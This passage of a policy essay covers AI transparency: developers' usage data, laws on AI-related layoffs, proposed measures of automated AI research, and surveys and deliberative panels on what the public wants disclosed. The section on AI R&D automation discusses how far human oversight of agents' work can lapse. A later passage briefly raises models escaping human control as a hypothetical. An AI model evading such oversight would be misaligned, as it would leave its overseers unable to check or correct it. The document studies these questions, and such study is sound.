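1. It takes an anonymised transcript and has Claude answer set questions about it. In the January edition, Anthropic used such questions to measure the user's and the model's skills, the difficulty of the task, how much Claude decided for itself, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.
2. A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, assigns the conversation to a work task.
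3. Anthropic matches that task to the occupation that typically performs it, and adds the occupation's usual wage from US government statistics.
4. It publishes results for groups of conversations.

The third step identifies the occupation a task belongs to, which may not be the user's occupation. A shop owner who asks Claude to check a lease may be counted as a lawyer. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot be sure what jobs users have, and its survey suggests that their jobs often differ from the occupations their tasks are assigned to. Managers were 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions. The first step has a different weakness, which is that Claude judges its own success.

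Anthropic also classifies each conversation as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together. These labels apply to conversations, not jobs. Someone who hands over every translation may keep a job that consists mostly of other work, and an analyst who works closely with Claude may do what three analysts did before.

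In June, Anthropic reported that work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations contained about twice as much text as those matched to the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude wrote more in each reply, but users also sent about one and a half times as many messages. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI was assisting these workers more than displacing them. That inference is weak, because the analysts in the invented example also stay involved in every report but may still lose three quarters of their hours.

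How much work people hand over to AI also depends on the product. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Augmentation could therefore become less common simply because people move to tools that work alone for longer.

For the same edition, Anthropic surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, but more than a third gave a junior colleague over a 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Their optimism may be justified, or people who already like AI may delegate more. The sample was also far from typical of the workforce. Only 12 per cent were women, and about 30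 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US employees.

Outside economists can analyse monthly totals for groups of conversations, and Anthropic has a public dashboard covering every US state and hundreds of occupations. But much of what economists would need for the market-report calculation remains inside the company.

| Question | What the June report gives | What only Anthropic can see |
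|---|---|---|
| Who uses Claude for what? | Shares of conversations by task and purpose | The conversations and accounts |
| How fast is a use growing? | Changes in its share | Changes in its total volume |
| What does a task cost? | Text processed, as a multiple of the typical amount | The actual amount and the cost of running the model |
| Does a customer rely on Claude more over time? | Averages for groups | Each customer's record |

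Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the conversations themselves, which can include medical questions and business secrets. Privacy is a weaker reason for giving the amount of text only as a multiple, since an average for a whole occupation doesn't identify anyone. But publishing the actual average could help a rival estimate Anthropic's costs.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), covered messages on consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025. Software classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them. The share unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year, and only about 4 per cent of messages were about programming. Computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30 per cent of Claude's use, so anyone who relied on Anthropic's data alone would think that AI was mainly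 a tool for technical work.

The study improved on Anthropic's method by linking a sample of users to employment records, in a secure system that released only grouped results, so it could connect use with people's actual occupations. But it left out business accounts, where employers are most likely to replace staff with AI. Anthropic includes business traffic but knows less about the people behind it. Economists cannot simply combine the two studies because the companies chose different categories, periods and products.

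### Economists on the payroll

Someone inside the company also has to decide which results to publish. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's possible harm to the economy (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Four unnamed people told the magazine that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, was one of those who left. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. He later joined METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's research.

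OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits, and that the company had widened its scope since hiring a chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that because OpenAI is releasing the technology, it should build solutions to hard problems and not only publish research about them. Wired's account is good evidence that some staff felt pressure, but outsiders can learn little from it about which findings, if any, OpenAI held back.

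Anthropic's economists have published results that workers will not welcome. In *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. In the fastest-growth cases of *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model that lets readers test their own assumptions, knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects.

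This record is evidence against a simple charge of suppression. But findings that are bad for workers can help a company that sells to employers. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic was closing more sales per salesperson, a result that could almost serve as advertising. A harder test of independence would be whether researchers could publish a finding that Claude saves customers less time than they expect.

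Anthropic's economists also fund researchers outside the company, according to its *Economics* page, though Anthropic still chooses whom to fund. A developer could do more by announcing its questions and publication dates in advance, so that outsiders would notice a missing result. Results are also hard to compare over time because Anthropic changed its sampling and classifiers in June.

### Laws on reporting job losses

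A survey by Anthropic (2026) found that job loss is Americans' most common fear about AI. In July 2026, two senators, one from each party, were seeking better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The main laws and bills put the duty to report such data on employers, so they apply to AI developers only as employers of their own staff.

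| Law or bill | Who reports | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Employers planning large layoffs | Whether the layoffs are related to AI | Changed in 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers giving layoff notices | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Workplaces with 75 or more staff that lay off at least 50, close or move far away | Jobs lost to AI, the functions it will take over and the type of system | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
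| New York AI Labor Information Act | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Yearly figures on jobs and hours lost or gained through AI | Passed in June 2026; still unsigned in September |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs | Before Congress |

New York's experience so far is discouraging. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI in a layoff notice there in the year after the state added a question about it. But Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI over the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts.

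The two figures cover different sets of layoffs, but both depend on the reason an employer gives. A company may be happy to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient but reluctant to say so on a government form. It may also not know why it cut particular jobs. If the firm in the invented example lost its largest client in the month it adopted AI, nobody could say exactly which analysts lost their jobs because of the software.

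California's more specific law requires employers to give workers, the state's employment department and local officials 60 days' notice of layoffs. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must also list the jobs and functions affected. The legislature chose that wording after a California State Assembly analysis proposed broadening the test. The department must publish a statewide summary every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) page doesn't include that date. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

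Legislators also removed a provision that economists would have found useful. Under an earlier version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an employer would have had to notify the state when it permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, or pay up to $500 a day. The final law instead requires the employment department to study AI's effect on hiring and report by 2028. If the companies Anthropic interviewed are typical, and most cut hiring before they cut staff, California's layoff notices will miss much of the change because they don't cover applicants who were never hired.

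New York's unsigned bill would cover this gap. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), employers would report the people AI displaced, the positions they chose not to refill because of it, and the new jobs it created. The state would publish yearly results by industry, region and business size. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* describes the employment figures as estimates, so they would still depend on employers' judgement. In early September, lawmakers were urging the governor to act (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that the fate of bills passed that session might stay uncertain until the end of December.

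### Economic measures of automated AI research

Safety researchers have begun to want some of the same figures, because AI could take over AI research too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and whether people can still oversee it. Most of the team was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI rather than an economics department, but three of the measures would be familiar to people who study factories.

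Economists first ask for the number of researchers, broken down by seniority and team. A fall could mean that a few people with AI now do what many did before. It could also mean that fewer people are left to check the AI's work, which is why a safety researcher would care about it. But the number may stay high or even rise as automation advances, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable when AI speeds up the others. The number may also fall because a company is short of money.

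Anthropic's employment study shows how an economic figure can matter for safety. By August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. An economist might see this as a productivity problem, while a safety researcher might see that most of the work gets no human review.

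The second measure is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, customers and AI agents used by its own staff. A growing share for internal agents, compared with customers, suggests more automation. But that share can also grow just because fewer customers are buying, and it falls if a new model does the same internal work with half the computing power.

The third is capital's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues define as computing costs for research divided by total research spending, including wages. That share should rise as machines replace people, but it also rises for other reasons, as an invented developer's accounts show.

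| Invented example | Staff and other costs | Computing | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1 billion | $2 billion | 67% |
| AI agents replace some staff | $0.75 billion | $2.25 billion | 75% |
| The company keeps its staff and trains a larger model | $1 billion | $3 billion | 75% |

The last two rows have the same share, although only one involves automation. Knowing how computing power is divided would help tell them apart, because internal agents would account for the increase in one case and training in the other. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the measures together.

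Companies already track research spending, staff numbers and computing power for accounting and planning, so these figures should be fairly cheap to produce. The most commercially sensitive of them is how a company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures on computing power and capital's share in confidence, and perhaps combine them for the whole industry. A combined figure protects each company but could hide the fact that one had automated far more than the others.

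Even accurate figures could arrive too late, because they measure automation that has already happened. AI might take over nearly every research task while progress still depended on people choosing what to study. If AI then took over that choice too, research could accelerate sharply with hardly any change in spending or staff numbers. A company that feared government intervention would also have reason to understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations verify the figures or collect some directly, for instance by running the staff surveys.

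## Asking users and the public what they need to know

Economists and safety researchers ask developers for figures they already know how to use. Most AI users belong to neither group, and surveys rarely cover what they would like developers to tell them. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, put the same questions to 250 end-users, 94 builders (who develop AI models or put them into products) and 56 policymakers (who work on AI regulation or advise on it).

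### The gap between what people want and what they find

The survey covered 13 transparency features. While using a product, people can see six of them, such as the sources for an answer, a plain-language explanation, or how confident the model is. The other seven concern the system and the company behind it, and include independent audits, information about training data, privacy information and a way to challenge a harmful answer.

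Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and reported whether an AI tool they used offered it. Smith and colleagues then calculated a gap score for each group in three steps:

1. They rescaled the average rating so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 100.
2. They took the percentage of people who said the feature was available, leaving out anyone who did not know.
3. They subtracted that percentage from the rescaled rating.

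For privacy information, the end-users' importance score was about 91, and 66 per cent of them said it was available, a gap of 25. The builders' importance score was about 87, and 80 per cent of them said it was available, a gap of 7. Companies mostly put this information in privacy policies and settings menus, and builders may be better at finding and understanding it there.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
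|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap across the 13 features | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for the model's confidence in its answer | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Say present practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of system cards or have used them | 29% | 73% | 68% |

On average, the three groups considered the features about equally important, but their gaps differ because end-users found fewer of them. A developer can therefore publish a lot and still leave end-users uninformed. Even the end-users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

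The scores are only a rough guide, because they subtract a share of people from an average rating. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5 and three quarters had it, the gap would be zero, even though a quarter would lack something they wanted. The scores also leave out people who did not know (121 of the 400 respondents for independent audits), which makes some features look more available than they are.

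The groups agreed on the main purposes of transparency, above all accuracy and privacy, but differed on details. End-users rated sources higher than the other groups did. Policymakers gave higher ratings to information about training data, reports on AI's effects on society, and independent audits. Builders cared more than end-users about clear limits on what a system should be used for.

These preferences also depended on the situation, so a single list would not suit even one person all the time. The share of end-users who put usage limits among the three most useful features was 12 per cent when they imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and 44 per cent when they imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours. Builders choosing a model for a customer service chatbot became more interested in audits, evaluations and other facts about how a company governs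 its systems.

Policymakers were also more likely to prioritise knowing whether AI had produced something. About a third did, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of end-users and builders. Smith and colleagues point out that California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 and one article of the EU's AI Act deal mainly with labelling AI-produced content. The comparison suggests that lawmakers may be giving users something they care less about. But the team recruited policymakers mainly through acquaintances and their contacts, so the 56 in the study may think differently from those who wrote the laws.

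The end-users were not a representative sample either. Most came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and all of them already used generative AI. Across the three groups, about two thirds of respondents were under 35, and almost a third lived in South Africa. The survey did not cover people who are affected by AI but do not use it themselves, such as a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot.

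The team chose the 13 features from earlier research and its own discussions. None concerns internal deployment or automated AI research, so we cannot learn from the survey whether end-users want to know about either. The team also held a more open-ended online focus group with 20 end-users, who mostly returned to accuracy, trust and privacy. One participant also asked of AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

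### Forced choices and an audit of 1,002 companies

People who rate features one at a time can call all of them important. In Smith and colleagues' survey, every group's average rating for every feature was at least 3.97 out of 5. Just Capital, an organisation that polls Americans about corporate behaviour and ranks companies, avoided this problem by making people choose.

Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,012 US adults that used maximum difference scaling. In this method, respondents see a few statements at a time and pick the most and the least important. The pollster repeats this with different combinations and calculates a weight for each statement from how often people picked it as most or least important. Someone who cares about both privacy and jobs has to choose between them when they appear together.

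The three highest priorities in Just Capital's survey were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Using AI to advance health, education and engineering ranked above concerns about disruption to work. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's survey, in which job loss was the most common fear, because someone can fear losing a job and still think that a company's first duty is not to deceive people. Anthropic also let people flag as many of 20 worries as they liked, while Just Capital made them choose between priorities for companies.

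A forced choice ranks items but doesn't set a minimum standard. Most people may still consider the lowest-ranked item essential, and the highest-ranked item may be only slightly more popular than the next.

Just Capital turned the public's priorities into nine areas of disclosure it could check in company documents and news reports. It consulted existing laws and standards, and tested its measures with some of the companies it would assess. Its *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports the results for 1,002 of the largest US companies. About three quarters disclosed something in at most one area, including 498 that disclosed nothing and 244 that disclosed something in just one. Only the software company Salesforce disclosed something in all nine.

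Few of these companies develop AI. The list includes banks, insurers, utilities and construction firms, and some may have little AI use to report. Just Capital counted nine large AI and computing companies among the 1,002: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. It did not publish separate scores for them, so we can learn almost nothing about frontier AI developers from the figure of 742. The 156 technology companies disclosed information in about two areas on average, and 31 per cent disclosed nothing. In a smaller review earlier in the year, two of six large AI and computing companies published a dedicated AI transparency report.

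Companies' disclosures did not match the public's order of priorities. Twenty-six per cent described board oversight of AI, but only 10 per cent had a policy that addressed harm, deception or manipulation, the public's first priority. Fourteen per cent had a policy that mentioned human oversight. The standard was also low, since a company earned the point for mentioning human oversight even if nobody there checked the AI's work.

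Some of the nine measures also mix disclosure with conduct. For example, a company scored on the jobs measure only if it had publicly linked changes in its workforce to AI during the past year. It scored zero if AI had not affected its workforce, but also if it had replaced staff with AI and not disclosed it.

### Whom Americans trust to decide

Three polls have asked Americans who should make decisions about AI or check its safety. The largest is the Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic sponsored and the polling company YouGov conducted in late 2025. Verasight, another polling company, paid for its own poll in June 2026 and published it as *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Just Capital, which sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with public expectations, ran the third in August.

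| Sponsor | Respondents | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Verasight | 1,690 | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, not sure 35%, companies 16% |
| Just Capital | 1,000 | Who should monitor AI safety? | A federal agency like the one that approves medicines 23%, not sure 20%, a coalition of AI companies 18% |

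Anthropic's 15 per cent figure is more credible because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of AI companies. Support for the government looks very different in the first two polls, but their questions differed too. Verasight did not offer independent experts as an answer, and someone who trusts experts most may still prefer the government to a company.

The 43 per cent for independent experts is encouraging for academics and outside evaluators who want to influence disclosure, but respondents may have had different experts in mind, such as computer scientists, doctors or economists. They also may not have considered whether an evaluator who works inside Anthropic's offices counts as independent.

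Only Verasight asked directly about disclosure. Eighty-nine per cent of its respondents supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Verasight did not mention drawbacks in the question, such as helping competitors or attackers, and the published answers do not include "not sure". When it asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Many of the 89 per cent had probably never thought about safety tests, but the poll is still good evidence that few people would object to publication.

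People may also want more than information. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent of respondents put legal liability for companies that cause harm among their top three answers, and 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power. A list of facts cannot provide either, although it could help an injured person prove a case.

### Six workshops at a hospital in Geneva

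In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) gave people more time to think. They chose 31 volunteers at Geneva University Hospitals, including 11 health professionals, three medical students and six patients, carers and parents. The rest included software developers and office staff. All 29 who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI. Thirteen had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 considered it important or very important.

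The group met for six workshops of an hour each:

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what would make it transparent. Nobody gave them an introduction first, so that they would start from their own concerns. The team sorted 275 comments into ten themes.
2. They sorted 26 possible items of information into essential, useful and accessory. The team had drawn the items from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Eighteen items remained.
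3. They considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot about symptoms to a tool that recommends treatment. For each item and each use, they rated the least transparency they would accept from 1 to 10.
4. They heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how AI systems can explain their answers and where such explanations fail, and then repeated the ratings.
5. Lawyers answered questions from the earlier workshops about liability, patient data, trade secrets and how much explanation the law requires.
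6. The team proposed practical solutions, and the participants voted on whether each was satisfactory, needed work or was unacceptable.

In the second workshop, 84 per cent of participants rated the right to have a person review an automated decision as essential. Sixty-eight per cent said the same about an explanation of the deciding factors, documentation of training data, and the model's confidence. Only 4 per cent considered environmental impact essential, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives every indicator equal weight.

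The participants wanted more transparency when AI had more influence on a patient's care. Their average minimum rose from 6.5 for the public chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations. The 20-minute technical briefing hardly changed these ratings, which suggests that the participants' demands did not come from ignorance of the technology, though a longer briefing might have had more effect.

The lawyers influenced the form of the solutions more than the list of concerns. The team wrote their advice into its proposals before the final vote, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues trace several accepted solutions to that advice: notices about how the hospital handles data, a charter for governing AI, and stronger external audits. Three workshops earlier, 52 per cent of participants had already rated independent oversight essential, and the lawyers helped find a lawful way for a hospital to provide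 it. They spoke before the team drafted its solutions, whereas the lawyers at Asilomar spoke when most of the scientists' rules were already in place.

We can't tell how the vote would have gone without the lawyers, since no second group worked without them. Legal advice didn't make every proposal acceptable. Of the 151 solutions evaluated, participants accepted 79 as they stood and rejected two, including a proposal to record AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. The team marked 44 others for discussion and 26 for rework. A proposed right to contact a person lost support in the most serious situations, where participants doubted that the hospital could provide it.

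The open start revealed that the 18 items the team had kept from the expert sources omitted data confidentiality and patient consent. Participants kept raising both, so the team added them before the last workshop. Confidentiality then became a top priority for the uses with more influence on care. The team might have missed this if it had only asked people to rate its list.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend their method rather than their figures, because 20 to 29 volunteers at one hospital cannot represent patients in general. The hospital also cannot act on all of the answers by itself. It can arrange for a doctor to review an AI system's decision, but if it buys a model from a developer, only the developer can document the training data.

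### Polls compared with deliberation

A poll can reach thousands of people in a few days, but Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, considers polls only a broad indicator of how the public would judge particular proposals. Polls work best when people already understand the choices. Most people know what it means for a company to protect their data, but far fewer could say whether they would rather know a model's score on a test of AI research or the share of computing power that goes to internal models.

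A pollster can explain unfamiliar terms in the question, but the explanation may affect the answer. People might readily agree that companies should reveal how much of their research AI does. They might hesitate if told that foreign competitors could learn from the figures, and become more supportive again if also told that the models could escape human control. Each version of the question could be accurate, and whoever chose between them would have considerable influence over the result.

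Deliberation gives people time to hear all three. The best-known version is the Deliberative Poll, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organises. Participants answer a survey, read balanced information, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. A control group answers the questions without joining the discussions. Suppose support for a reporting rule rises from 50 to 65 per cent among the participants and from 50 to 55 per cent in the control group. Outside events probably explain five points of the participants' increase, and deliberation probably explains the other ten.

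The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used this design in October 2025 for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It brought together 202 people from across the United States to discuss Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Another 273 people served as a control group. The topics included housing, health care, consumer rights and the legal duties of developers. A panel could examine a draft disclosure law in the same way.

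People's first answers to a poll may be a poor guide to what they would want after learning more, because discussion can change their minds considerably. Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy?* reports on events where hundreds of people spent 12 hours discussing subjects such as climate change and democratic reform. Their opinions shifted consistently and moved closer together across party lines. But discussion doesn't always improve people's opinions, since participants may move towards whichever view the briefing presented best.

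The organisers of a deliberation have even more influence than a pollster, because they choose the reading material and the experts as well as the questions. The Geneva team reduced this influence by letting participants speak first. That brings out concerns people already have, such as medical confidentiality, but it would hardly have produced a question about unreleased models. A panel setting a disclosure agenda could begin with its own concerns, then hear proposals from safety researchers, economists and others, and rank everything together.

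Deliberation is also slow and expensive, and people with several jobs or small children may be unable to give up 12 hours. Polls can include more of them. A sensible organiser might therefore use a poll to find out which concerns are widespread and a panel to work through those that involve unfamiliar facts or difficult compromises.

### Whether anyone must act on the answers

The Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 reported to a city council that could turn its advice into law. AI companies have organised much larger public consultations, but decide for themselves what to do with the results.

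For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests that a user might make of a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. To compare their preferences with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to that document. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

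Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In an internal review, OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not offer enough legitimacy. OpenAI had also chosen the requests itself, and none of the changes concerned what it reveals about training data, tests or internal models.

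Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* came closer to addressing disclosure. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft and four other companies worked with the Stanford lab to consult 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as buying something for a user. Participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The end-users in Smith and colleagues' study had cared much less about labels identifying AI, perhaps because someone who opens a chatbot already knows that it is AI. Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for further discussion but announced no change in what the companies would disclose.

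No frontier AI developer appears to have changed what it discloses about its systems because of a public-input exercise. Public input may still have had some influence, since a company can act on a suggestion without saying where it came from, but nobody outside the company could then check whether the suggestion had affected its decision.

Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* criticises "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to speak but keeps complete control over the outcome. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, written by people involved in Stanford's online deliberation platform, is more sympathetic. But it also concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asks for public input to become a regular part of governing technology.

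People also disagree about what kind of participation to aim for. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises an earlier OpenAI call for democratic input for reducing democracy to a polite discussion among a representative group. Democracy also includes protest, organised opposition and the chance to remove people from power. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must be able to contest a company's arrangements, which means asking who decides, and how those people settle disagreements and account for the result.

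Companies have some reason not to commit in advance to following a panel's recommendations, since a panel might ask them to publish a security weakness or customer data that the law protects. They could still promise to answer every recommendation in public and give reasons for each refusal. Outsiders could then dispute those reasons, which they can't do when a company says only that it listened.

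### The case for democratic governance in October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Austin (2026) argued more broadly in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials were making the most important decisions about AI in private. Austin began with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice and that the federal government seemed unwilling to stop him.

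Two recent events supported the argument. In late September, the leaders of the frontier companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate tests before release and reports of incidents. The companies compared it to the organisation through which the American stockbroking industry polices itself. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises that organisation, and Austin pointed out that no public agency would supervise the new one. The companies could therefore agree among themselves on what to report about an incident.

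Austin wanted any replacement to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cited a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That question included a possible drawback, unlike Verasight's question about safety tests. But 72 per cent of Just Capital's respondents supported slowing or pausing AI development, so many people may not have seen a slowdown as a drawback.

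A defender of the government could fairly answer the charge that officials ignored public opinion by saying that Americans elected their president and Congress, and that elected leaders may go against the polls. This answers Austin's complaint about procedure less well, because neither the White House agreement nor the new standards body came from a vote in Congress, and the public could not follow the negotiations. The 86 per cent agreed that there should be standards, but not on who should write them or what companies should have to report, so their view would not settle what should replace the agreement and the standards body.
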